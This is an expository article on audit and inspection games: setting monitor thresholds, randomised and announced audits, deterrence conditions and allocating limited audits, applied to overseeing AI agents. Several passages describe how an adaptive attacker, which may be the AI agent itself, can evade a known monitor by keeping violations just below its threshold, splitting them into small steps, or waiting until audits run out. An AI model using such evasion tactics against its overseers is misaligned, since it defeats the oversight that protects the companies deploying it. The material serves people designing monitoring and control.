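# Setting audit thresholds as a game against an adaptive attacker

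## Monitors, thresholds and an opponent who adapts

An audit game is a mathematical model of a contest between an inspector, who cannot check everything, and a party that may break the rules and has some idea of where the checks fall. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection this way because a party that wants to conceal illegal actions can manipulate the data, and because the inspector has limited resources and must use them strategically. Early models dealt with arms control and nuclear material, and later ones with airport patrols, fraud and spam. In 2026 several research groups applied audit games to AI agents, which are language-model programs that run commands, edit files and send data on a person's behalf.

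### Scores, thresholds and scarce attention

An agent working at a company may take thousands of actions a day, far more than the staff can read. The company therefore runs a *monitor*, an automatic check that gives each action a suspicion score. It also sets an *audit threshold*, and any action that scores at or above it gets flagged or goes to a human auditor. The *audit budget* is the number of audits, or hours of audit work, available in a period. Two error rates measure how well a threshold works. The *false-alarm rate* F is the share of innocent actions that the monitor flags, and the *miss rate* M is the share of violations that it fails to flag. Raising the threshold lowers F and tends to raise M.

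Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both F and M for a monitor in daily use. Claude Code is a programming agent, and in its auto mode a separate classifier checks the riskier actions before they run and blocks those it classes as dangerous. A fast first stage, set to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own employees. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut F to 0.4% but raised M from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. The 17% is a rough figure, because each of the 52 cases moves the rate by about two percentage points.

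Human review is no easy substitute for a monitor. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the study in support of its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless. Still, the decline within a session suggests that an audit budget has to account for reviewers' attention as well as their hours, because people who must review everything soon review little of it carefully.

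### A threshold the attacker knows

Suppose an agent pays 10,000 of a company's invoices a day, and a monitor scores each payment from 0 to 100. The auditors have time to check 200 payments a day. Past records show how many innocent payments reach each score, and a threshold of 60 would flag about as many payments as the auditors can check. On those records the threshold works well, missing 5 of 50 thefts, or 10%.

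Now suppose the *attacker* knows the threshold. The attacker is whoever chooses whether and how to break the rules: the agent itself, an outsider who has hijacked it, or an employee who gives it instructions. Suppose also that a larger theft leaves a larger trace, so a theft worth r to the attacker scores exactly r. The attacker's best choice is then a theft that scores just below the threshold.

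| Threshold | Innocent payments flagged per day | F | Largest theft that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 | 3% | 49 |
| 60 | 200 | 2% | 59 |
| 70 | 100 | 1% | 69 |

At a threshold of 60, the attacker takes 59 each time, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 100%. The auditors still use their whole budget, checking 200 innocent payments a day, and find nothing. Their log looks the same as it would if nobody were stealing. Re-tuning the threshold on fresh data does not restore detection, because the attacker moves to the highest score that still passes. Lowering the threshold to 50 reduces each theft by 10, but requires 100 more audits a day than the company's budget allows. A known threshold therefore still limits the size of each violation, even when it detects none.

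The assumption that score and worth rise together is less restrictive than it looks. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) lets the defender use any classifier against an attacker with many possible attacks, and proves that in equilibrium the defender needs only thresholds on the attacker's reward.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

The company in this example is the *designer*, the party that chooses monitors, thresholds and audit probabilities. The *attack policy* is the attacker's rule for choosing which violation to commit, if any. The *detection function* D(r) is the probability that the designer detects a violation worth r, and the *penalty* c is the amount detection subtracts from the attacker's payoff. The attacker's average payoff is r − c·D(r). The designer loses the value of undetected violations and pays for audits and false alarms.

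A player's *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the penalty is 100 and the threshold is fixed at 60, the attacker's best response is to steal 59, which gains 59. Stealing 100 would certainly be detected and would gain nothing.

A *mixed strategy* is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the company tosses a coin each morning to choose a threshold of 50 or 70. It still flags an average of 200 innocent payments a day, as with the fixed threshold of 60, but the auditors now face 300 on some days and 100 on others. A theft of 69 passes on half the days and earns an average of 69 − 50 = 19 after the expected penalty, while a theft of 49 always passes and earns 49. The coin therefore lowers the attacker's best payoff from 59 to 49 with the same average number of audits. If the penalty were only c = 30, the attacker would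 ignore all of these rules, take 100, accept certain detection and keep 70.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, work one out for two AI models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answer. The solver gains g by misbehaving, for instance by passing off a guess as a sound answer, and loses c if an audit exposes it. The auditor earns k for a catch, pays a for every audit and pays a further f when it audits an honest answer. If the auditor never checks, the solver does best to misbehave. If the solver always misbehaves, the auditor does best to check, and then the solver does best to behave, after which checking is a waste. No pair of fixed choices is stable so long as g lies between zero and c and a catch is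 worth more than an audit costs. The only equilibrium is mixed:

- the auditor checks with probability g / c;
- the solver behaves with probability (k − a) / (k + f).

With g = 2, c = 10, k = 10, a = 1 and f = 2, the auditor checks 20% of answers, which makes the expected penalty for misbehaviour equal to the gain. The solver behaves 75% of the time, which makes the expected value of an audit zero. Each probability keeps the other player indifferent between its options. Doubling the penalty to 20 halves the audits to 10% but leaves misbehaviour at 25%, because the auditor in this model also acts in its own interest and audits less. Agarwal and colleagues add that in general two models learning by small steps need not settle at the equilibrium.

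### Moving first

The designer can sometimes do better by giving up the freedom to react. Under a *Stackelberg commitment*, the designer fixes an audit rule first, and the attacker responds knowing the rule but not its random draws. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the gain with a small abstract game. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

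| | Column c | Column d |
|---|---|---|
| Row a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Row b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, row a is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so it picks column c, and each gets 1. If the leader instead commits publicly to playing a and b with equal probability, the follower gets an average of 0.5 from either column. If the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour and picks d, the leader gets the average of 3 and 2, which is 2.5. Assuming this tie-break is harmless, because playing b slightly more than half the time makes d strictly better for the follower and barely lowers the leader's payoff. Researchers in arms control and safeguards call this kind of public commitment inspector leadership.

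### When both sides dislike false alarms

In a *zero-sum* game one player's gain is always the other's loss. The invoice example comes close, since the company loses what the attacker takes. False alarms are a further loss to the company, but they hardly change the analysis if the attacker is indifferent to them, because the attacker can't change how many innocent payments a given rule flags. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) sets up a similar model in which the attacker's gain from an attack is the defender's loss and false alarms carry a separate penalty. Equilibria in this model exist only in mixed strategies, because both players have reason to be unpredictable.

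Many monitored parties care about false alarms. An honest factory owner does not want to be accused of diverting nuclear material, and a programmer does not want a monitor to block harmless work. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) ranks the outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Inspector | Inspected party |
|---|---|---|
| Legal behaviour, no alarm | 0 | 0 |
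| Legal behaviour, false alarm | small loss | small loss |
| Violation, detected | larger loss | larger loss |
| Violation, undetected | largest loss | gain |

Both players lose from a false alarm, so the game is not zero-sum. Both also prefer compliance with no alarm to a detected violation. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) gives the usual reason for counting a detected violation as a loss for the inspector, which is that any violation means the inspection regime has failed to deter. The designer wants a rule under which the other party chooses to comply, and false alarms make compliance less attractive.

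How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. In Claude Code's auto mode, a blocked agent is told the reason and tries another way, so Anthropic points out that a false alarm usually leads to a single retry. If every alarm ended the session, the same false-alarm rate F of 0.4% would be a serious problem for long tasks.

### Why the question now concerns AI

Automatic checks have begun to replace human approval as the normal safeguard on AI agents. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A fixed check that runs on every action of a widely used agent gives an adaptive opponent many chances to learn the check's threshold.

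An AI system can be treated as an attacker even if one doubts that it has payoffs. Agarwal and colleagues define incentives narrowly, saying that a model has an incentive towards a behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. In this sense, an attacker need not intend anything. Training that rewards persuasive answers and penalises only the errors an auditor finds can push a model towards errors the auditor misses. They trained a small solver and auditor together on programming problems, adjusting the rewards as the two adapted, and report up to 52% fewer hallucinations than with their best baselines. This is evidence that the joint incentives matter in training, but the experiment did not test an audit threshold in deployment.

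Other proposals apply the case for random audits to AI. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random samples to the audits that a threshold triggers, so that agents cannot learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes an audit scheduler with a fixed budget per cycle that randomises which of an agent's claims it checks, on the ground that predictable audits amount to no audit for an agent that games them. This is right for claims that the agent knows nobody will check, but it goes too far for thresholds, since the known threshold of 60 still held the thief to 59. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* describes how research on AI control, which studies the safe use of models that may be misaligned, has also treated its evaluations as a game between the designer of a protocol and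 a *red team* (people or programs that play the attacker).

### AI oversight as a security game

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating all of AI oversight as a Stackelberg security game, a model that police and coast guards have used to plan patrols. In such a game, the designer commits to a random allocation of a few resources across many targets. The attacker sees the probability that each target is covered and picks one to attack. Both players' payoffs depend on which target is attacked and whether it is covered.

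Their first application is auditing training data. Developers train models on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and a dishonest annotator can corrupt some of these. Studies they cite found that poisoning 1 to 5% of such preference data can shift a model's outputs. The designer would commit to a rule for rechecking samples and annotators at random, with more checks on the data that most affect the model. Kim and colleagues note that existing filters treat poisoning as a static classification task, and so may encourage attackers to craft inputs that fall just below the detection threshold, as in the earlier example of the theft of 59.

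The second application assigns scarce reviewers to fields such as coding, medicine and law before a model's release. Errors in coding may be frequent but fairly minor, while errors in medicine may be rarer but far more harmful. In the third, a company with several models of different cost and reliability decides which model should handle each task. The "attacker" in these two cases may be a malicious user, but it may also stand for bad luck, with failures assumed to occur wherever protection is weakest. This assumption is cautious, but it can waste effort because ordinary failures do not move to the places that reviewers neglect.

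Kim and colleagues concede that no attacker will see the whole audit rule. They still assume an attacker who sees all of it, because annotators can learn parts of a real rule, such as which samples tend to get a second look. They argue that a rule that withstands an informed attacker is likely to withstand a less informed one.

The small game of rows and columns shows that this does not hold everywhere. If the leader plays a and b with equal probability but the follower does not see the commitment and picks column c, the leader gets 0.5, less than the 1 available without any commitment. Korzhyk and colleagues show that the designer loses nothing by assuming observation in many security games. When a resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set, every optimal Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. But this result assumes that the attacker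 strikes only one target. With several simultaneous attacks, the two kinds of strategy differed in a relatively large share of the games they tested. An annotator who corrupts hundreds of samples, or an agent with thousands of chances a day, looks more like an attacker who strikes several targets.

The proposal appeared in a conference track for new ideas and contains no solved example or experiment. Kim and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. The payoffs are hard to estimate because the designer would need to work out how much harm each corrupted sample causes, from noisy data that change over time and from annotators who may collude. Part of the audit pattern also leaks, so the designer must choose random audits without knowing how much of the pattern outsiders can see. Finally, the proposal assumes an attacker who knows every audit probability, and an organisation that plans for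 such an attacker may guard against violations that its real opponents would never find. Kim and colleagues leave open what guarantees a weaker and more realistic attacker would allow.

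## Choosing a false-alarm rate when the inspected party can choose to comply

In the invoice example, some theft was always worth committing, so the threshold could only limit its size. An arms-control inspector can hope to prevent violations entirely, because a state that has signed a treaty may prefer to comply with it. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, describe the inspector's principal aim as deterring violations through the risk of early detection. Here the inspector is the designer and the inspected party is the potential attacker. The main problem is to find how many false alarms the inspector must accept to make compliance the inspected party's best response.

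### From sampling to testing

In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) gave an inspector a fixed number of checks to use on a series of events, such as items leaving an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Dresher allowed that the inspected party might have tampered with the population to hide a violation.

The smallest interesting case of the game has two periods, one inspection and at most one violation. The violator gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector is present. If the inspector always comes in the same period, the violator can safely use the other. In the solution given in *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspector should come in the first period with probability 1/3. An immediate violation then succeeds two times in three and earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. Waiting earns the same, because one time in three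 the inspector has already used the inspection and the second period is safe.

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, let the inspector announce its inspection probabilities in advance. The inspected party has promised to comply, so it cannot openly threaten to violate in response. Maschler also introduced the assumption that a detected violation is a loss for the inspector. Suppose the inspector loses 0.5 from a detected violation and 1 from an undetected one. Without an announcement, the party violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector loses 2/3 on average. If the inspector announces that it will inspect in the first period with probability 1/3, the party complies in that period and violates in the second only if the inspector has already used its one visit. The inspector's average loss falls to 1/3.

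In this small game, inspections are always accurate. Real evidence is noisy, and Avenhaus and colleagues build their general model around a statistical test. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994) work out such a model for a plant that handles nuclear material in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*. The inspector adds deliveries to the opening stock, then subtracts shipments and the closing stock to calculate how much material is missing. This figure works like a monitor's suspicion score. Measurement errors make it differ from zero even at an honest plant, so the inspector raises an alarm only when it exceeds a threshold.

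In Avenhaus and Zamir's game, the plant's operator gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses c from a detected one and loses f from a false alarm. The inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation, v from a detected one and e from a false alarm. Both get zero if the operator complies and there is no alarm. Avenhaus and Zamir assume that v and e are less than 1, and that f is less than c, so a false alarm hurts an innocent operator less than detection hurts a guilty one.

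### The best test against the worst violation

An operator who wants a certain amount of material can take it all at once or a little in each of several accounting periods, and the inspector does not know which plan the operator has chosen. Avenhaus and Zamir first hold the false-alarm rate F fixed and treat the choice of test and the choice of diversion plan as a zero-sum game over the probability of detection. The inspector picks the test with the lowest miss rate against whichever plan is hardest for that test to detect. Repeating this for every F gives a curve M(F), the lowest miss rate the inspector can guarantee. M(F) falls from 1, when the inspector never raises an alarm, to 0, when the inspector always does.

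If the measurement errors are normally distributed, the best test adds up the missing material over all the periods and compares the total with one threshold. Each period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock, so the intermediate stocks and their measurement errors cancel out of the total.

Suppose two periods have independent errors of equal size, and the operator needs an amount equal to twice the standard deviation of the total error. A test on the total with F = 2.36% misses 49% of violations. If the inspector instead tests each period separately with the same overall F, an operator who takes half of that amount in each period escapes detection 64% of the time. An AI agent that can split a large violation into many small steps poses a similar problem. A monitor that adds up suspicion over a session may catch violations that a monitor of single actions misses.

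Adding up all the readings means waiting until the end, which is harmless only if early detection has no value. For a two-period game where early detection does have value, Avenhaus and Zamir prove that the inspector should use a threshold in each period, and that a higher first reading should lower the second threshold. The operator also sees the first reading and abandons the diversion if that reading is too high. The equations were too complex to solve exactly, so Avenhaus and Zamir solved them numerically.

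### The deterrence condition

The inspector still has to choose F. An operator who complies suffers a false alarm with probability F and so gets −fF on average. One who violates gains 1 with probability M and loses c with probability 1 − M. Compliance is a best response when

−fF ≥ M − c(1 − M),

which rearranges to

M(F) ≤ (c − fF) / (1 + c).

The right-hand side is the highest miss rate that still deters. If false alarms do not hurt the operator, it is c / (1 + c), which is 9% for a penalty one tenth of the gain, 50% for a penalty equal to the gain and 91% for a penalty ten times the gain. If false alarms do hurt the operator, raising F lowers the miss rate, but it also lowers the highest miss rate that still deters, because compliance becomes less attractive.

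Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and have mean 0 for innocent actions and mean 2 for violations. Let c = 1 and f = 0.5.

| Threshold | F | M | Average payoff from complying | Average payoff from violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 69% | −0.003 | +0.38 |
| 1.985 | 2.4% | 49% | −0.012 | −0.012 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 31% | −0.033 | −0.38 |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 16% | −0.079 | −0.68 |

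The two payoffs are equal at a threshold of about 1.985, where F is 2.36%. The rule deters even though it would catch only about half of violations. A stricter threshold would only add false alarms, since this operator already complies. The monitor's information keeps F this low. An inspector who had no data and raised alarms at random would have to flag two-thirds of innocent cases (F = 1 / (1 + c − f)) to achieve the same deterrence.

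With c = 0.1 and f still at 0.5, no threshold deters violations. A violator's average loss can never exceed 0.1, so compliance can be the better choice only if the false-alarm rate F is at most 20%. At false-alarm rates that low, the monitor misses at least 12% of violations, which is enough to make violating profitable.

This example breaks the assumption that f is less than c. When the assumption holds, some value of F always deters violations, because an inspector who always raises an alarm catches every violator. But the required F may be impractically high. With c = 0.1 and f = 0.05, it is about 28%, and few organisations could audit more than a quarter of their innocent actions.

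A rule can also be too strict to deter violations. If c = 1 and f = 2, compliance is a best response only for F between about 2.7% and 47%. Above that range, an innocent party suffers so many false alarms that it would do better to violate.

### Why an unannounced rule leaves some violations

If the inspector chooses F without announcing it, the deterring rate of 2.36% and full compliance do not form a Nash equilibrium, because the inspector would do better to stop raising alarms if the operator were certain to comply. The same reasoning applies in the game between solver and auditor.

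In equilibrium the inspector still uses F = 2.36%, which leaves the operator indifferent. The operator violates just often enough to make that F worthwhile for the inspector, with probability

q = e / (e + (1 − v)S),

where S is how fast the miss rate falls as F rises. At the threshold of 1.985, S is about 7.2. If a false alarm costs the inspector e = 0.1 and a detected violation costs v = 0.5, the operator violates 2.7% of the time.

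The inspector's costs affect only how often the operator violates. If e doubles to 0.2, F stays at 2.36% but the violation rate rises to 5.3%, because the inspector needs more violations to justify the same number of false alarms. An organisation that finds false alarms expensive may therefore face more violations even if it doesn't change its threshold.

### Why announcing helps

An announced and binding rule removes the inspector's temptation to relax. Avenhaus and Okada prove that the inspector should then set F at the break-even point and use the test with the lowest worst-case miss rate, and that the inspected party complies. At that point, complying and violating are equally good for the inspected party, and a tiny increase in F would make complying better.

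In the example, the inspector's average loss falls from 0.023 to 0.0024, which is the loss from the remaining false alarms. The operator's average payoff does not change. Avenhaus and Okada add that various international safeguards systems notify the inspected party of their procedures.

The announcement has to be credible. Once the rule works and the inspected party complies, every alarm is false, and a manager who judges the monitor by how many violations it catches will want to raise the threshold. If the inspected party expects this, the announcement will not deter violations.

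Announcing the rule also brings no gain to an inspector who does not mind violations. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, models ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where a passenger either buys a ticket or risks a fine. In equilibrium, the company checks a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, it checks 5% of trips, so a dodger pays 3 per trip on average, the same as an honest passenger. With these payoffs, the company would gain nothing by announcing its rule and inducing everyone to pay. An arms-control inspector does gain from an announcement, because even a detected violation counts as a loss for the inspector.

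Avenhaus's model predicts that fines just cover the cost of the checks. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests the shortfall arose partly because habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before a check.

An inspector who announces a rule should therefore still hide its random draws. Avenhaus analyzes a game with one surprise visit during a year and a thorough inspection at the end, in which the violator's gain grows with the time before detection. If the visit never errs, his formulas imply that deterrence requires a penalty of at least 50% of a full year's gain when the party can see the visit happen, but only about 37% when it cannot. The visible visit requires a higher penalty because a party that has seen it knows that it can violate undisturbed for the rest of the year.

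### What a penalty can mean for an AI model

The deterrence condition requires an attacker with something to lose. An employee who misuses an AI agent may lose a job, but an outsider who has hijacked the agent loses little even if the company shuts it down, so c is close to zero for that attacker.

If the model itself is the attacker, shutdown penalises it only to the extent that its behaviour depends on opportunities it would lose. *Recursive Inspection Games* covers a case close to this, in which detection ends the game and carries no further penalty. Suppose there are ten periods, two inspections and one planned violation. The inspector does best to choose the two periods at random, and the violation succeeds 80% of the time. Even if the inspector announces this rule, a party that can count the visits complies until the inspections have run out, then violates, and still succeeds 80% of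 the time. Shutdown alone delays this violation without making it any less likely, so a company that relies on shutdown has good reason to hide how much of its audit budget it has used.

A company could also shut the model down after every alarm, without investigating. An innocent model would then lose as much as a guilty one, so f would equal c. In the example with c = 0.1, the F needed for deterrence would be about 32%, compared with 25% if the model lost nothing from false alarms. Investigating alarms carefully lowers the required F, but it is high mainly because the penalty is small.

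Retraining can penalise a behaviour without the model fearing anything, in the narrow sense of incentives that Agarwal and colleagues use. If a developer subtracts a penalty c from the reward whenever an auditor detects a violation, they can use the deterrence condition to check which behaviour gets more reward on average during training. The developer also chooses c, which an arms-control inspector usually cannot do.

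A very large c makes almost any miss rate acceptable, but if the training process penalises every alarm, including false ones, f grows with c. The model may then learn to avoid harmless work that looks suspicious. The inspection game leaves this out, because its inspected party can only comply or violate and cannot do less work. The training signal also depends on violations that occur and are discovered during training, so it may do little about a kind of violation that first appears in deployment.

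Retraining could also deter a model, as shutdown does, if the model acted to preserve aims that it expected retraining to change. A developer relying on this would need evidence that the model's behaviour responds to the prospect of retraining. Without such evidence, the cautious assumption is that c is zero.

### When nothing deters

If c is zero, no useful test satisfies the deterrence condition, and the attacker violates at any threshold. A model of pure detection is appropriate against such an attacker, whom no penalty can deter. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of a textbook on data verification, criticises models of this kind for leaving out legal behaviour, which inspected parties choose in the vast majority of cases.

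Avenhaus and Zamir mention an equilibrium of "open conflict", in which the operator always diverts material and the inspector always raises an alarm. A company cannot always raise an alarm, because nearly all the actions it monitors are innocent. It can still use the curve M(F) to find the best test for each false-alarm rate F, but must then choose F by weighing missed violations against false alarms and the audit budget.

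A threshold chosen for a fixed violation rate can differ greatly from the deterring threshold. With the same monitor and the same inspector losses, e = 0.1 and v = 0.5, if 1% of actions are violations whatever the company does, the threshold that minimizes the inspector's expected loss is about 2.5, which misses 69% of violations. If the violation rate is 0.1%, that threshold rises to about 3.65 and misses 95%.

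By this standard, the deterring threshold of 1.985 looks wastefully strict, although it would stop every violation by a party with c = 1 and f = 0.5. A company that tunes its threshold to the violations in its past records could choose 2.5, at which such a party gains an average of 0.38 by violating.

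## Spreading a limited number of audits over unequal risks

The deterrence condition covers one kind of violation. Most organisations have to watch for several kinds, which are worth different amounts to an attacker, and cannot audit them all often enough to deter every one. They have to divide their audits among these kinds, and an attacker who knows the division will choose the violation with the highest expected gain.

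### The audit game

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, model this problem with a hospital in mind, where employees sometimes open patients' records without a good reason. There are n targets, such as n accesses to records, and the hospital has time to audit one. It announces the probability p with which it will audit each target, and the attacker then picks one target to attack. If a violation pays the attacker R when the hospital misses it and P when the hospital catches it, an attack earns on average

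(1 − p)R + pP.

Blocki and colleagues assume that a regulator or a journalist will expose the violations the hospital misses, so the hospital's payoff is higher when it catches a violation itself. An extra target with a payoff of zero for both sides can represent the attacker's option of not breaking the rules.

In the inspection games the penalty was given in advance, but here the designer also chooses a penalty level x between 0 and 1, which lowers P by x for every target. This penalty level reduces the designer's own payoff by ax, even if nobody breaks a rule, because a fearful workplace is less productive. The designer randomizes only the audits and keeps the penalty level fixed, because a punishment policy has to be consistent.

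### The equalising rule

With the penalty fixed, suppose the designer wants to hold the attacker to an average payoff of m. A target with R ≤ m needs no audits, because even a missed violation there earns no more than m. For any other target, setting (1 − p)R + pP equal to m gives

p = (R − m) / (R − P).

A lower probability would let the attacker earn more than m, and a higher one would waste audits on a target the attacker already has no reason to prefer. The designer lowers m until these probabilities use up the audit budget.

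Suppose an AI agent makes one payment, one data export and one file edit each day. A fraudulent payment is worth 10 to the attacker if the auditors miss it, a stolen export 6 and a sabotaged file 2. Each is worth −10 if they catch it. The auditors can do three audits every five days, or 0.6 a day on average. If file edits need no audits, m has to satisfy

(10 − m)/20 + (6 − m)/16 = 0.6,

which gives m = 2.44. The auditors should check the payment with probability 7.56/20 = 0.378 and the export with probability 3.56/16 = 0.222. They can ignore the file edit, because 2 is less than 2.44. The table compares this with other ways to spend the same 0.6 audits.

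| Rule | Payment | Export | File edit | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal auditing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6, from the payment |
| Payments only | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 6, from the export |
| In proportion to R | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 3.33, from the payment |
| Equalising | 0.378 | 0.222 | 0 | 2.44, from either |

Equal auditing wastes two-thirds of the budget, since 0.2 audits a day on payments alone would also hold the attacker to 6. Auditing only the most valuable target does no better, because the attacker attacks the export instead.

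Extra audits bring diminishing returns. The first 0.2 audits a day lower the attacker's payoff from 10 to 6. The next 0.45, split between payments and exports, lower it from 6 to 2. After that, file edits need audits too, and it takes another 0.39 to lower the payoff from 2 to zero. Removing all gain from violations therefore takes about 1.04 audits a day.

The rule sets the probability of auditing each action, which can differ greatly from the share of the auditors' time that each type of action takes up. If the agent makes 10 payments and 50 exports a day and the auditors can check 15 items, the equalising probabilities are 37.9% for payments and 22.4% for exports. About 11 of the 15 audits then go to exports, the less valuable target, because there are five times as many of them. All these figures assume that audits never miss a violation, but the quick, noisy checks that often come before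 an audit do miss some.

### Solving one program for each target

So far the designer has tried only to make the attacker's payoff small. But the company can lose more or less from a violation than the attacker gains. Suppose the company loses 4 from a missed fraudulent payment, 20 from a missed data theft, and nothing from a violation it catches. It would then much rather face an attempted payment fraud than an attempted data theft.

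Blocki and colleagues solve such games by extending Conitzer and Sandholm's 2006 method. For each target in turn, the designer assumes that attacking it is the attacker's best response and finds the best audit rule under that assumption. The steps below show this for 0.6 audits a day.

1. Assume the attacker goes for the payment. Choose the probabilities that minimise the company's loss, on condition that the payment pays the attacker at least as well as the export or the file edit. The answer is 0.378, 0.222 and 0, with an average loss of 2.49.
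2. Assume the attacker goes for the export. The probabilities come out the same, but the average loss is 15.6.
3. Assume the attacker goes for the file edit. The payment and the export would each have to pay no more than 2, which takes 0.65 audits, so this program has no solution.
4. Assume the attacker does nothing. This takes about 1.04 audits, so it has no solution either.
5. Keep the best result, which is the loss of 2.49 from the payment.

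With the penalty fixed, each step is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even with thousands of variables.

Blocki and colleagues prove that the equalising pattern still holds when the two sides' payoffs differ. Apart from edge cases, every target other than the one under attack either gives the attacker exactly the same payoff as that target or gets no audits. If an audited target gave the attacker a lower payoff, the designer could do better by moving a little audit probability from it to the target under attack.

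### When the designer also chooses the penalty

A harsher penalty can replace audits. In the example, changing P from −10 to −20 cuts the attacker's best payoff from 2.44 to 0.47 with the same 0.6 audits a day. The designer has to weigh this reduction against the drawbacks of harsher penalties.

Choosing the penalty makes the problem much harder to solve, because the attacker's payoff now contains the product of x and p. The programs are no longer linear or even convex, so a search that improves the rule a little at a time can get stuck at a rule that is better than similar rules but not the best overall. Repeatedly halving the range of penalties fails for a similar reason. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with seven targets in which the designer's best payoff rises and falls several times as the penalty increases.

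Another approach is to solve the linear programs for each of many evenly spaced penalties. This works, but if penalties are very costly, the spacing must be extremely fine, so the running time can grow exponentially with the number of digits in the inputs.

The 2013 algorithm avoids this by using the equalising pattern. It sorts the targets by R and tries each possible cut-off below which targets get no audits. All targets above the cut-off must be worth the same to the attacker, so the penalty alone determines every audit probability. The algorithm then maximises a function of one variable by finding the roots of a polynomial. The result comes as close to the optimum as the designer likes, and the running time grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of targets. An exact answer is not always possible, because the best penalty can be an irrational number.

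This difficulty is probably less serious than it sounds for most organisations. Blocki and colleagues (2014) point out that nobody knows the payoffs in such a game exactly, so high precision has little value. In their experiments they simply tried penalties 0.005 apart.

### Auditors who can check only some things

The 2014 paper also allows for several auditors, each of whom can check only some of the targets. A manager may review only the people who report to her, and a privacy specialist may not be competent to audit payments. The designer chooses a probability for each auditor-target pair. The probabilities for any one auditor can add up to at most 1, as can those for any one target.

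The designer must turn these probabilities into work schedules, and a theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that this is possible. Any table of probabilities that respects the two limits is a weighted average of assignments in which each auditor has at most one target and no target has more than one auditor. The designer computes the assignments and their weights, then draws one assignment at random each period, using the weights as probabilities.

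Restrictions on who can audit what create bottlenecks. If only certain auditors can check a group of targets, the audit probabilities in that group cannot add up to more than the number of audits those auditors can do. Suppose the agent makes ten exports a day and only one person can review them, at a rate of one a day. Each export then has at most a 10% chance of being audited, and a theft earns at least 6 − 0.1 × 16 = 4.4. Auditing 28% of payments limits a fraudulent payment to 4.4 as well, so hiring payment auditors beyond that point does not reduce the attacker's best payoff.

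The program is also faster to solve when written with these group limits instead of a probability for every pair. In the 2014 tests, this cut the running time for 200 targets and 100 auditors from 234 minutes to 81. The number of group limits can grow very large when auditors' areas overlap in complicated ways, but it stays manageable if the targets fall into a few types or each manager reviews only her own staff.

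Blocki and colleagues also let the designer set a separate penalty for each target. The best penalty for the target the designer expects to be attacked is zero. Penalties on the other targets steer the attacker towards the violation the designer would rather face, and penalising that violation too would make it less attractive. This follows from the model, but few organisations could defend punishing every violation except the one they expect.

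### Many agents who may misreport

A company that runs thousands of copies of an AI agent, or an agency that pays benefits, faces many possible attackers at once. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a designer who pays agents according to what they report about themselves. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people who declare less than $2,000 in countable assets. Each agent has a true type and may report a different one to get a higher payment. The designer commits to an audit vector, which lists the probability of auditing each kind of report, and pays for every audit. If an audit exposes a false report, the agent incurs a penalty at least as large as the payment.

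An agent who falsely reports type k earns, on average, the payment for k minus the audit probability times the penalty. This amount does not depend on the agent's true type, so all liars favour the same reports. An agent lies only if this amount exceeds the payment for telling the truth, so only agents with low honest payments lie. If the designer audits only the highest report, the liars move to the next one down.

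The remedy is an *equalised audit vector*. The designer picks a value u for lying and audits each report that pays more than u with probability

(payment − u) / penalty.

This is the equalising rule again, with the payment as R and the penalty as R − P. Das and colleagues use a version in which one report is worth u to a liar and the others very slightly less, so that the designer knows which false report to expect.

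To find the best vector, the designer considers every combination of the lowest truthful type and the report that liars use. For each combination, the designer's payoff is linear in u between two neighbouring honest payments, so only values of u next to the two ends need checking. The number of candidates grows with the square of the number of types, and so does the running time, because the algorithm evaluates each candidate from running totals.

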